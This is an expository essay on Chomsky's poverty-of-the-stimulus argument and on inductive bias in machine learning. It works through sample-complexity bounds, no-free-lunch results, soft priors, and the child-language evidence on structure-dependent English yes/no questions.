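# The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument and whether strong inductive bias explains learning from very few examples

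## What the argument says and what inductive bias means

The linguist Noam Chomsky developed the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in the 1960s. Children learn a grammar that covers vastly more sentences than they have ever heard, and the sentences they did hear are compatible with many other grammars. Chomsky concluded that something besides those sentences must steer them to the right grammar, and he proposed that children are born with knowledge of language. Much of modern linguistics developed around this claim, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the argument "the existence proof for the possibility of cognitive science". Its opponents, usually called empiricists, think general-purpose learning can explain how children learn grammar, and the two sides have disagreed for sixty years.

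A similar question arises in machine learning. Most learning programs need many examples, but some can recognise a handwritten character from one specimen or solve a puzzle after two or three worked examples. Such a program may have extracted a lot from very little, or its designers may have already built in most of the answer, so that the examples only had to select among the few remaining possibilities. The program's score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Both disputes are about how strong that bias is, what it concerns and where it came from.

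### The argument in four steps

The cognitive scientist Lisa Pearl, in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, lays the argument out in four steps. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. A target rule underlies what speakers say, and the learner has to find it among competing rules.
2. The evidence that reaches the learner fits the target rule and at least one competitor equally well.
3. Learners reliably arrive at the target rule anyway.
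4. Therefore learners bring something to the task, prior to this evidence, that favours the target rule.

The argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". A single learner could guess the right rule by luck, but if all children guessed, they would end up with different rules, and they don't. The philosophers Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, point out that children in one community hear quite different samples of speech and still come to share essentially the same judgements about sentences. If the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows with hardly any further assumption. People disagree about whether the evidence really fails to separate the rules, and about what sort of "something" the conclusion supports.

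Whether evidence can decide between rules depends on which rules the learner is considering. The best-known case is the rule for turning English statements into yes/no questions, but an invented example of Pearl's is simpler. A child is weighing two rules for question words such as "what". Under the strict rule, the word always goes to the front of its clause ("What did this penguin do?"). Under the loose rule, it may go to the front or stay where it is ("This penguin did what?"). The loose rule permits every sentence that the strict rule permits, so no sentence that follows the strict rule can contradict it. If the strict rule's competitor instead says that question words go to the front in main clauses but stay where they are in embedded ones, the single sentence "I saw what this penguin did" is enough to rule that competitor out.

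The child heard the same English in both cases, and only the list of competitors changed. Learning theorists call the set of rules or functions a learner can end up with its hypothesis class. According to Pearl, a claim of poverty has no definite meaning until its author states that class, the target, the evidence that reaches the child, and how much of that evidence the child can use. For example, a child who cannot yet follow embedded clauses gets no help from "I saw what this penguin did", however often it comes up.

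That sentence is direct positive evidence, a correct example of the construction under study that rules out the competing rule. Children might also get negative evidence, meaning corrections such as "you can't say that", but parents seldom offer it and children mostly ignore it. (In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about what a learner can do with correct sentences alone.) Indirect evidence falls between the two, and the child has to infer something about the rule from it. The second step of the argument is weakest here, because evidence can be compatible with two rules and still support one better than the other. Suppose the loose rule, if true, would leave the question word in place one time in ten. The chance that a hundred questions in a row would all have the word in front is then 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. No sentence has contradicted the loose rule, yet a learner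 who weighs probabilities has excellent grounds to drop it. Such a learner still has a bias, since it must assume that speakers use more or less everything their grammar allows, but that assumption is about samples in general and isn't specific to question words.

### From some bias to innate grammar

The four steps imply that the learner has a bias but don't specify what kind. Ramsey and Stich found three versions of Chomsky's argument, often conflated, each with a stronger conclusion than the last.

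The weakest conclusion, called minimal nativism, is that children come to language with an innate learning mechanism that strongly favours some grammars over others. A video recorder or a puppy exposed to the same sentences as a child doesn't acquire a grammar. Hardly anyone disputes this conclusion. Even the philosopher W. V. Quine, who was sceptical of innate ideas, described the empiricist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck" in innate mechanisms for learning.

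Anti-empiricism goes further and claims that the child's biases are not ones an empiricist can allow. No one can refute every possible empiricist theory in turn, so Chomsky chose a stand-in at least as capable as any of them, a competent scientist. She is given the sentences a child would hear and has to find the grammar. She may analyse the data however she likes, invent hypotheses and prefer simple ones. But she may not learn the language, because then she could test her hypotheses against a speaker's intuitions, which the child doesn't have at the start. According to Chomsky, she would fail because, although she could easily think up the right grammar, she could also think up any number of wrong ones that fit her data, and she would have no way to tell them apart.

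To establish this, Ramsey and Stich say, the Chomskyan needs pairs of grammars that are about equally simple, agree on the sentences children are likely to hear, and disagree on sentences children are unlikely to hear. One of their examples comes from the linguists Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot. In "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max", the word "one" can stand for "story" or for "funny story". One candidate grammar allows only the "story" reading, while the other correctly allows both. It seems unlikely that every child has heard a sentence that shows which grammar is right. The argument needs a good number of such pairs, though, and each is open to the objection that children do hear the deciding sentences, or that some indirect evidence would have been enough.

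Chomsky concluded that children have innate information about the properties all human grammars share, so they never have to consider most of the wrong grammars. This is the strongest conclusion, and Ramsey and Stich call it rationalism. It rests on an inference to the best explanation. Chomsky called it the only substantive proposal available, which was a fair point as long as there were no others.

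A neural network that learned English grammar would affect the three conclusions differently. It would not challenge minimal nativism, because the network too would have to favour some grammars over others. Defending anti-empiricism would require new pairs of grammars, chosen to defeat the network's general-purpose methods as well as the scientist's. Rationalism is the most vulnerable of the three. Ramsey and Stich grant that some imaginable successes would show it to be false, and the obvious candidate is a network that learned from what a child hears, with nothing about language built in.

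Pearl distinguishes "prior" from "innate", because a child may bring to one construction something she learned earlier from another. An account of this kind must also explain how she learned the earlier thing, and the chain of explanations has to end at something that children have and kittens lack. That something need not be about grammar. A bias can be domain-specific, meaning it concerns one subject, such as syntax, or domain-general, like a preference for simplicity or a good memory for sequences. Pearl accordingly divides nativists into linguistic nativists, who think at least one innate ingredient is specific to language, and non-linguistic nativists, who think none is. One solid case would prove the linguistic nativists right, while their opponents have to explain every case.

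Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that there is a bias, that it is specific to language, and that it is innate knowledge of grammar. The first is well established, but a good deal of writing on the subject proves it and then asserts the third without separate evidence.

Machine-learning researchers concluded independently that every learner needs some bias. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any ground for choosing between generalisations other than their fit to the training examples, and he showed that a program without one can only repeat the examples it has seen. Shalom Lappin and Stuart Shieber applied this to linguistics in a 2007 article on machine learning and universal grammar. They argued that if every learner has a bias, finding one in children is no discovery, and the open question is whether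 it is strong or weak. Their strong-bias learner starts with a narrow class of grammars that already have the structure of human language, and needs data only to settle a few details. Their weak-bias learner starts with a wide class and general-purpose preferences, and learns most of the grammar's structure from data. Lappin and Shieber thought the success of weak-bias methods in language engineering gave some tentative support to the weak-bias view of children. The strength of a bias is separate from whether it is specific to language. A preference for simplicity is domain-general and can be very strong, while a single built-in fact about syntax is domain-specific and may leave nearly all of the grammar to be learned.

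### What a large class costs

Strength, at least, has a measure. Suppose a learner has a finite hypothesis class H, and from it picks any hypothesis that fits every training example. Let ε be the error rate one is willing to tolerate on new cases, and δ the risk one is willing to run that the learner does worse than that. Then the following number of examples is enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

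where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. David Poole and Alan Mackworth prove it in a few lines under the heading *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets any one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The chance that any of them survives all m examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), and if we require this to be no more than δ and solve for m, the formula drops out. The proof needs the training examples and the later test cases to come independently from the same source, whatever that source is. It also needs the class to contain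 something that fits the examples, since otherwise the learner has nothing to pick.

Suppose a learner has to work out which objects belong to some category, and each object has ten yes/no attributes (red or not, heavy or not, and so on). There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible objects. Setting ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 means the learner should be right on 90 per cent of new cases, with 95 per cent confidence.

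| What the learner may choose from | Size of class | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible category | 2^1024 | 7,128 |
| Conjunctions, such as "red and not heavy" | 59,049 | 140 |
| A list of eight rules | 8 | 51 |
| One rule | 1 | 30 |

A category is any way of sorting the 1,024 objects into yes and no, so there are 2^1024 categories. A conjunction requires, forbids or ignores each of the ten attributes, so there are 3^10 conjunctions. The figure of 140 is a standard classroom one and appears in the lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory*. For thirty attributes, a 5 per cent error rate and 99 per cent confidence, Poole and Mackworth give figures of 752 examples for conjunctions and nearly 15 billion for all categories.

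The 7,128 examples in the top row should look absurd, since the world has only 1,024 objects. The formula gives a number that is sufficient but larger than necessary. If all objects were equally likely, around 1,800 random draws would get this learner to 90 per cent, because it would have met some 83 per cent of the objects and could guess right on half of the rest. It would do this by memorising, without learning anything about objects it has not met.

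The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, so a class twice as large needs about seven more. The bottom row shows that checking a single rule the learner had in mind from the start takes 30 examples, so the learner with eight rules uses only 21 of its 51 examples to choose among them. This arithmetic is why a system that does well after a few dozen examples raises suspicion. It couldn't have done that if it had kept all 2^1024 categories open and on an equal footing, so something must have cut the list down in advance.

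### Small and wrong

A small class helps a learner only if it contains the right function, and the formula does not help find such a class. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19 (after 18 the count starts again at 0). A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

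Almost everybody answers 0, because f(x) = x fits. The function f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, but it gives f(0) = 9. It is the sum of x and (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), a product that is zero at exactly the three points observed. This cubic belongs to a family as small as that of the straight lines, so its fit can't be dismissed on the ground that there are 130,321 cubics to choose from. There are 19 × 19 = 361 lines a₁x + a₀, and also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. In each family exactly one function fits the three observations, and the formula gives both families the same guarantee.

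Suppose the truth is f(x) = x. The difference between x and any member of the cubic family is a cubic, which has at most three roots modulo 19, so each of the 361 functions available to the learner with that family is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs. Likewise, if the other function is the truth, every function available to the learner with straight lines is wrong on at least 16 inputs.

The cubic family is rigged, because Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from a function they had already fitted to the observations. The guarantee covers only a class that the learner fixed before seeing the data. But this objection applies only to how they chose the class. A learner who had started with the cubic family would have met that condition, and would have found the straight lines just as arbitrary. Preferring low powers of x doesn't work as a general rule either. The function that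 equals 0 for x up to 9 and 10 for larger x is very simple, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, divides a learner's error into the error of the best hypothesis in its class and the amount by which the hypothesis it picks is worse than that best one. A small class keeps the second part low but has no bearing on how good the best hypothesis is. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who summarizes the theory this way: if you choose a small set of hypotheses in advance and "by good fortune" one of them agrees closely with the data, you may trust it. The theory gives no method for choosing the set, and the same guarantee applies to small classes of very complicated rules as to small classes of simple ones. A learner therefore needs a small class that contains the true rule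 or one close to it.

More data will eventually show that a class is wrong. A fourth observation, f(0) = 0, would rule out every member of the cubic family. But a learner that has to perform after three examples may never see a fourth.

### Preferring without excluding

An inductive bias can be a hard restriction, which excludes some hypotheses, or a soft preference, which keeps every hypothesis available but makes some easier to reach. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that a learner should nearly always use soft preferences. Its standard example of a hard restriction is the convolutional network, an image-processing network that applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so it cannot treat a cat on the left differently from a cat on the right, even if the data show that it should.

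Wilson's simplest illustration is curve-fitting. One could restrict a learner to straight lines and parabolas, or let it use powers of x up to the fifteenth, and each choice goes wrong on some problem: the parabola can't follow a complicated curve and the fifteenth-order polynomial overreacts to a few noisy points. Wilson keeps all the powers but has the learner minimise

(misfit to the data) + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1,

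where w_j is the coefficient on the j-th power of x. The penalty grows with the power, so the learner uses high powers only when the data make it worthwhile. He compared the three options on three target curves of differing complexity and a range of sample sizes, averaging over a hundred fits. The penalised polynomial was as good as or better than both of the others throughout. He also cites experiments on physical symmetries in which a soft preference often matched a built-in constraint, and clearly beat it where the symmetry held only approximately.

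The theory follows suit. Give each hypothesis h a weight P(h) before any data arrive, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. This is the learner's prior. Wilson's version of the guarantee, for error measured on a scale of width Δ and n examples, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound now depends on how much weight the learner gave in advance to the hypothesis it ended up with, instead of on the number of hypotheses. Equal weights on a finite class make P(h) equal to 1/|H|, which gives the old ln|H| as a special case. The earlier proof for a learner that fits its examples perfectly goes through with the same change, so the ten-attribute example can be run again. Suppose the learner puts half the weight on the eight listed rules, shared equally, and spreads the other half over all 2^1024 categories. If the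 truth is on the list, 58 examples suffice instead of 51. If it isn't, the learner needs 7,135 instead of 7,128, whereas a learner restricted to the eight rules could not succeed with any number. With only seven extra examples in either case, the learner can still learn a category that isn't on its list.

The prior weights can also favour hypotheses with shorter descriptions, which is how Wilson explains why very large neural networks can generalise well even though they are able to fit pure noise. A trained network that compresses to a small file has, in effect, a large prior weight. One such calculation guaranteed, with 95 per cent probability, that a network with millions of parameters would have an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

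Ebtekar and colleagues would probably reply that only half of the problem of choosing a class goes away, and the numbers support this.

A learner that rules out no hypothesis will always find one that fits the data, so it need not underfit. Whether that hypothesis holds up on new cases still depends on whether the learner's preferences suit the problem. The learner in the example did well with 58 examples because the true hypothesis was among the eight it favoured. A learner that favoured eight others would have needed thousands of examples. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that one can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both.

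### No free lunch

A family of results called no-free-lunch theorems shows that no preference is right for every problem. The version that Ebtekar and colleagues use can be proved by counting alone. Suppose a function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n inputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with what it has seen. For any unseen input and any output, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output there, so all outputs have equal support. In the modulo-19 example, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and they divide evenly over the nineteen possible values of f(0). With ten yes/no attributes and 140 different objects seen, 2^884 categories remain, and half of them include any given unseen object while half exclude it.

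A learner that starts with equal weights on all functions therefore never does better than chance on new inputs, however much data it has seen. Testing on held-out data doesn't help. If the learner draws functions at random from those that fit the training data until one also passes the test, that function's predictions on inputs outside the training and test data are still random guesses.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to biases learned from experience. We may favour f(x) = x because simple functions have worked well before, and a program can likewise pick up its biases from earlier tasks. But each past task can be treated as one example, with the next task's function as the thing to predict. If every sequence of tasks is equally possible, the tasks already solved support every candidate for the next function equally.

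They make the same point about evolution with an imaginary, infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with that number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. If the first generation was an even mix of all possible functions, one in nineteen of the survivors will survive a new number on day four, the same share as with no selection. Selection doesn't improve the odds because, in the original population, creatures that got some numbers right were no more likely to get others right.

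It's fair to object that functions are not all equally likely in the real world. Nearly all possible functions are patternless lists, but most real problems have patterns. Ebtekar and colleagues agree, and add that evolution did not start from an even mix either, because molecules form simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones. But the assumption that the world is mostly patterned in ways that suit us is itself a bias, and a learner cannot get it from data without already having one. Ebtekar and colleagues would ground this bias in a preference for short computer programs, judged relative to the information the learner already has. The proposal has its critics, and Ebtekar and colleagues concede the main difficulty with plain simplicity: a program's length depends on the language used to write it, so any set of weights amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg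 makes the more modest claim that no bias has an absolute justification, but that learners always start from beliefs they don't currently doubt, and theory can advise them on how to proceed from there.

Much as in Pearl's point about prior knowledge, children and machines can get a bias from earlier learning. In machine learning this is now usually done by pretraining, in which the learner trains on other data and brings the results to the new task. Explaining a bias this way moves the question back to the earlier learning, which had its own bias and drew on information that a count of the new examples leaves out.

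### What to ask of a learner that needs few examples

"It had a strong inductive bias" is a poor explanation of a learner's success, since every learner that generalises has a bias and a bad one would have led to failure. The explanation has to specify what the learner had before it saw the data and where that came from. The source could be a designer who knew what form the answer would take, earlier training on related tasks, evolution, or a general preference that nobody chose with this problem in mind. Eight rules that an engineer wrote after looking at the test are worth much less than the same rules from a learner that had never seen the problem.

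One way to test whether an inductive bias explains a learner's performance is to remove it and measure how far performance drops, which engineers call an ablation. If performance hardly changes, the bias was not the explanation. Giving the learner a problem that doesn't fit its assumptions is equally informative. The modulo-19 learners behave identically on three observations, and only changing the true function shows what each had assumed. Nobody can run these tests on a child, which is one reason the linguistic dispute has lasted so long.

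A weaker bias with more data can sometimes do as well as a strong one. The learner with 59,049 conjunctions reaches the same performance as the learner with eight rules if the true rule is on both lists, but it needs 140 examples instead of 51. In such cases, the strong bias improves sample efficiency, meaning that the learner needs less data to reach a given level of performance, and the value of this depends on how scarce the data are. If the learner with the weaker bias never catches up with any realistic amount of data, more data cannot replace the strong bias. Chomsky claimed that this is the situation for children learning grammar.

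## English yes/no questions: the original case

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "is", "can" or "will", to the front. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" Chomsky's best-known example of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns statements with two auxiliaries, where the speaker has to choose which one to move.

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, set out two candidate rules for forming yes/no questions. The linear rule moves the leftmost auxiliary to the front. The structural rule moves the main clause's auxiliary in front of the subject. Take the statement "The man who is tall is in the other room". The leftmost auxiliary is the "is" in "who is tall", so the linear rule gives "Is the man who tall is in the other room?", which is ungrammatical. To apply the structural rule, the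 speaker has to divide the sentence into phrases. The first "is" belongs to a relative clause within the subject, "the man who is tall", so the main clause's auxiliary is the second "is". Moving that one gives the correct "Is the man who is tall in the other room?"

Linguists call a rule structure-dependent if it refers to phrases and clauses instead of positions in a string of words. The linear rule looks simpler because a child only needs to recognise auxiliaries to apply it. The structural rule also requires the child to identify phrases, whose boundaries are mostly inaudible.

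Simple questions can't show which rule is right. The table adds a third rule, "move the last auxiliary", because a sentence that rules out one wrong rule can still be consistent with another.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the last auxiliary | Move the main-clause auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is tall. | Right | Right | Right |
| The man who is tall is in the other room. | Wrong: "Is the man who tall is in the other room?" | Right | Right |
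| The dog is chasing the cat that is running. | Right | Wrong: "Is the dog is chasing the cat that running?" | Right |

To separate the linear rule from the structural one, a child needs a question whose corresponding statement has another auxiliary before the main clause's auxiliary. "Is the man who is tall in the other room?" is such a question. It contradicts the linear rule, but it also fits a looser rule that lets speakers move any auxiliary. A child who had started with the linear rule could also keep it and add the structural rule as a second way of asking questions. Crain and Nakayama thought this made the linear rule hard to unlearn, so children would do better never to adopt it.

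### Chomsky's claims from 1965 to 1980

In 1965, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky first mentioned that the question rule depends on structure. In 1968 he added that the language learner knows that only structure-dependent operations are available. By 1971 he was calling structure dependence an "innate schematism applied by the mind to the data of experience", and saying that a person could quite possibly go through life without hearing an example that decides between the two rules. In 1975 he wrote that the child's mind contains the instruction "Construct a structure-dependent rule, ignoring all structure-independent rules". In a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980, he said that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without the relevant evidence and still use the right rule, unerringly, on the first occasion.

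A remark about the form of a rule had become two factual claims, that children never use the linear rule and that they hardly ever hear the sentences that would rule it out. Chomsky offered no data for either claim. In the 1980 debate, he also said that people rarely produce these sentences themselves. This is a problem for him because, as Pullum and Scholz (2002) point out in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, some adults might then have the linear rule without anyone noticing.

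### What children do

Crain and Nakayama tested the claim about children's behaviour on thirty children aged three years two months to five years eleven months. One experimenter worked a doll of Jabba the Hutt, and the other gave the child instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The instructions never contained a finished question, so the children had to form one themselves. Jabba then looked at a picture and answered yes or no. Each child practised on three simple questions and then had six with a relative clause inside the subject.

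The fifteen younger children, with an average age of four years three months, got 31 of 81 questions right, or 38 per cent. The fifteen older children, who were a year older on average, got 70 of 87 right, or 80 per cent. Of the 67 wrong answers, 39 had an extra auxiliary ("Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?"), 15 were restarts ("Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?") and 13 were errors of other kinds. None of the 67 had the form that the linear rule produces ("Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"). A child who always moved the last auxiliary would have got all six test sentences right, so the experiment included a control sentence, "The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking", and 26 of 28 answers to it were grammatical.

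The absence of linear errors is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the children made many other errors. If one child in twenty used the linear rule, about a fifth of samples of thirty children would include none who did. The errors with an extra auxiliary are also ambiguous. A child who says "Is the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" hasn't moved anything. The "is" at the front could be a copy from the main clause, a copy from the relative clause (which would break structure dependence) or an all-purpose question marker, like "est-ce que" in French. Crain and Nakayama concluded from a second experiment that these errors came from the difficulty of producing long sentences, not from a wrong rule. Children do add extra auxiliaries more often when the relative clause is long, and the same children get other questions right. Children might also get the right answers for a reason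 that has little to do with syntax. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested to Crain and Nakayama that a principle such as "don't move anything out of a clause that states background information" would account for all their sentences equally well.

In later versions of the test, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008, *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*) found that children do occasionally make the linear error. Even at six and seven, children got only around 65 per cent of complex questions right. Pullum and Scholz mention a study of eleven Japanese teenagers who had learned simple English questions but not relative clauses. Japanese forms questions by adding a particle, with no movement. One of the eleven made linear errors. It is therefore too strong to say that learners never make these errors, but they are rare, and a learner who had adopted the linear rule would make them nearly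 every time.

Experiments of this kind cannot show where the children's rule came from. By the age of three, children have heard millions of words, so we would expect them to avoid the linear rule whether they were born avoiding it or learned to avoid it from what they heard.

### What children hear

Pullum and Scholz challenged the claim that the evidence is missing by looking for sentences that would rule out the linear rule. They argue that any kind of question counts if the linear rule would get it wrong. "When will the man who is in charge be back?" rules it out as well as a yes/no question does. In a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, they found such a question after reading only fifteen ("How fundamental are the changes these events portend?"). They found others in a script of the television comedy *Mork and Mindy*, in Oscar Wilde, and in a recording of adults talking to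 a two-year-old called Nina ("Where's the other dolly that was in here?"). The linguist Geoffrey Sampson had already pointed to a line of Blake's that many English children know, "Did He who made the lamb make thee?"

Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. They used Betty Hart and Todd Risley's recordings of the speech around 42 American children. Children in families on welfare heard the least, and the figures suggest that they hear about 10 million words by the age of three. At four words an utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30 per cent of what parents said to children was questions, which makes 750,000, and if one question in a hundred is of the deciding kind, the child has heard 7,500. Even if this is ten times too high, 750 remain, and Pullum and Scholz ask why that shouldn't be enough. They don't claim to have shown that children learn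 the rule from these sentences, but they say that linguists who think children can't should have to show it.

The one-in-a-hundred figure came largely from newspapers. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, checked it against speech to children. They went through all 56 files of the Nina recordings. Pullum and Scholz had reported on one of these files, which turned out to have more deciding sentences than any other. Legate and Yang also added counts from recordings of another child, Adam.

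| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions among them | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Deciding yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding questions with "what", "where" and so on | 14 | 4 |

The recordings contain none of the yes/no questions that Chomsky discussed. Brian MacWhinney, who runs CHILDES, the archive that holds the recordings, later searched about three million utterances addressed to children and found one such question.

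To decide how many examples would be enough, Legate and Yang looked for another choice between two options that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking toddlers often leave out subjects ("want cookie"), and they stop at around three. Linguists have proposed that children learn that English requires subjects from sentences like "There's a cat", where "there" only fills the subject position. These made up 140 of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2 per cent. Dutch and German children also learn where the verb goes at about three, from sentences that are about as common. French children learn a different fact about verb position before they are two, from evidence that makes up about 7 per cent of what they hear. If frequency determines when children learn a rule, the evidence for a rule they know by three should make up about 1.2 per cent of what they hear.

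The deciding questions fall far short of the benchmark. Legate and Yang give 0.068 per cent for Nina, but this is a share of questions, while the benchmark is a share of all sentences. As a share of all sentences, Nina's figure is 0.03 per cent, which is forty times lower than the benchmark, as Legate and Yang say.

At Nina's rate, a child who hears the 2.5 million utterances in Pullum and Scholz's estimate would hear about 750 deciding questions by the age of three, which is almost exactly their cautious fallback figure. Adam's rate gives about 490. The counts therefore don't contradict that figure, though both would be lower without questions such as "What's that you're drawing?", which Legate and Yang think a child might analyse in another way. The two sides disagree about whether several hundred examples are enough when a child hears 30,000 for a comparable lesson, forty times Nina's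 total.

The benchmark can't settle that. It assumes that children know the rule by three years two months, the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, but the younger group in that experiment got most of its complex questions wrong. More importantly, the number of examples a child needs depends on how she learns. If she thinks the two rules equally likely and trusts what she hears, one deciding sentence is enough. If she adjusts her confidence only slightly after each sentence, as in Yang's own model of acquisition, she needs a steady supply of them. Legate and Yang's point that the linear rule isn't the only competitor may be stronger. Simple questions also fit "move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number", and a learner with no bias would have to rule that out too.

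### Learning from pairs of words

A learner does not need to wait for the deciding sentences if other sentences provide indirect evidence. In 2005 the psychologists Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen tested how well a very crude model could learn from such evidence. The model counted which words followed which in about ten thousand utterances that mothers had addressed to children under two, none of which was a deciding question. It then scored new sentences by multiplying the probabilities of their word pairs. Reali and Christiansen gave it a hundred pairs of questions, each made up of a grammatical question and the version with the wrong auxiliary at the front. The model scored the grammatical question higher in 96 of the pairs.

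The questions "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" and "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" share most of their word pairs. Only the correct one contains "who is", "is hungry" and "hungry ordering", and only the other contains "who hungry", "hungry is" and "is ordering". Mothers say "who is" all the time and almost never say "who hungry".

Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues found in 2008 that the model's success was mostly an accident of English spelling. "Who is" and "that is" are common in speech to toddlers because of sentences like "Who is that?" and "That is a doggie", which contain no relative clauses. English uses the same words to begin a relative clause. When Kam and colleagues had the model treat the relative "who" and "that" as separate words from the other "who" and "that", it lost most of its advantage. It also did badly on related questions in English and Dutch, including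 ones like Crain and Nakayama's "Is the ball that the girl is sitting on big?". In that question, "the" follows "that" in both versions, so the familiar pair "that is" can't help.

A more basic limitation is that the model ranks strings of words and cannot connect a question to the statement it comes from, whereas a child has to know what the question means. Reali and Christiansen's result mainly shows that a learner can pass a test of structure dependence without having learned anything about structure. Researchers have since given the same test to neural networks, which can in principle use much more than adjacent words.

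### Comparing whole grammars

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, asked whether an ideal learner, given the speech that Adam heard, would conclude that English has hierarchical phrases, meaning phrases inside phrases. They considered the whole grammar rather than the question rule alone because children learn it all at once, so evidence about statements and noun phrases can affect what children conclude about questions.

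They replaced each word with its word class (determiner, noun, auxiliary and so on) and removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complicated ones, which left about 2,300 distinct sentence patterns. They then compared several kinds of grammar:

- a flat grammar, which is simply a list of the patterns in the data;
- a grammar that allows any word class to follow any other;
- regular grammars, which build a sentence one word at a time from left to right and have no reusable phrases;
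- context-free grammars, which have units such as "noun phrase" that can go anywhere a noun phrase is allowed, including inside another one.

Only the context-free grammars are hierarchical in their sense. Bayes' rule gives each grammar G a score in the light of the data D:

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G)

P(G) is the prior, which favours grammars with fewer and shorter rules. P(D | G) is the fit, the probability that the grammar would produce the observed sentences. A grammar that permits many sentences must spread its probability over all of them, so it gives any particular set a low probability. A grammar that just lists the observed sentences fits perfectly but is very long, while one that permits any string of words is very short but fits badly.

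A small invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose every sentence is a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and each noun phrase has one of four forms: a pronoun, a name, "the dog" or "the big dog". This gives sixteen sentence patterns. A phrase grammar needs ten symbols, three in the sentence rule and seven across the four noun phrase rules. A list grammar contains every pattern heard so far, written out in full. Assume that each symbol makes a grammar ten times less probable before any sentences are heard, and that all the patterns a grammar permits are equally likely under it.

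After two short patterns, "she sees him" and "she sees the dog", the list needs only seven symbols, so it is 1,000 times more probable in advance than the phrase grammar. It also fits 64 times better, since it gives each pattern a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/16, so the list wins. After twelve patterns of average length, the list has 54 symbols. It still fits about 32 times better, but it is now 10^44 times less probable in advance, so the phrase grammar wins overwhelmingly. A learner who adopts the phrase grammar also accepts four patterns it has never encountered.

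Perfors and colleagues found something similar in Adam's data. When they used only the handful of most frequent patterns, a grammar without hierarchical phrases scored best. With larger sets, including the full one, a context-free grammar did. That grammar could also produce correct questions with a relative clause inside the subject, though the data contained none. It did so by combining a rule for simple questions (an auxiliary, a noun phrase, and the rest) with a rule, needed for other sentences, that noun phrases can contain relative clauses. The regular grammars would have needed extra rules for relative clauses in that position, and nothing in the data justified adding them.

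In 2011 Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Chomsky replied that a grammar can have hierarchical phrases and still contain rules that ignore them, so showing that English has phrases doesn't show that its rules must refer to them. They also thought the explanation should cover which meanings a sentence can have, not just which strings are grammatical. "Can eagles that fly eat?" asks whether eagles that fly are able to eat. It can't mean "Is it the case that eagles that can fly eat?", although that is a sensible question. The string is grammatical, so a learner that only has to predict strings never has to work out which of these it means.

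Perfors and colleagues had partly conceded the point in advance. They said they were not trying to explain the question rule itself, and that Chomsky and Berwick might well be right about what the argument originally meant. But the Perfors result does answer a version of the argument that many people had accepted, which claims that the sentences children hear are too poor even to show that English has hierarchical structure.

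### The list of grammars on offer

Perfors and colleagues accept that a learner can only learn structures it can represent, and their learner could represent context-free grammars from the start. Without these, the best remaining grammar can't produce the complex questions. So the learner did need a bias, and part of it lies in the set of grammars it can represent. Chomsky described a hard restriction under which children never consider linear rules, whereas the Bayesian learner considers linear grammars, prefers one when it has little data, and gives it up when it has more. Perfors and colleagues argue that the ability to represent hierarchies is not specific to language, since people also use it for family trees, organisations and plans.

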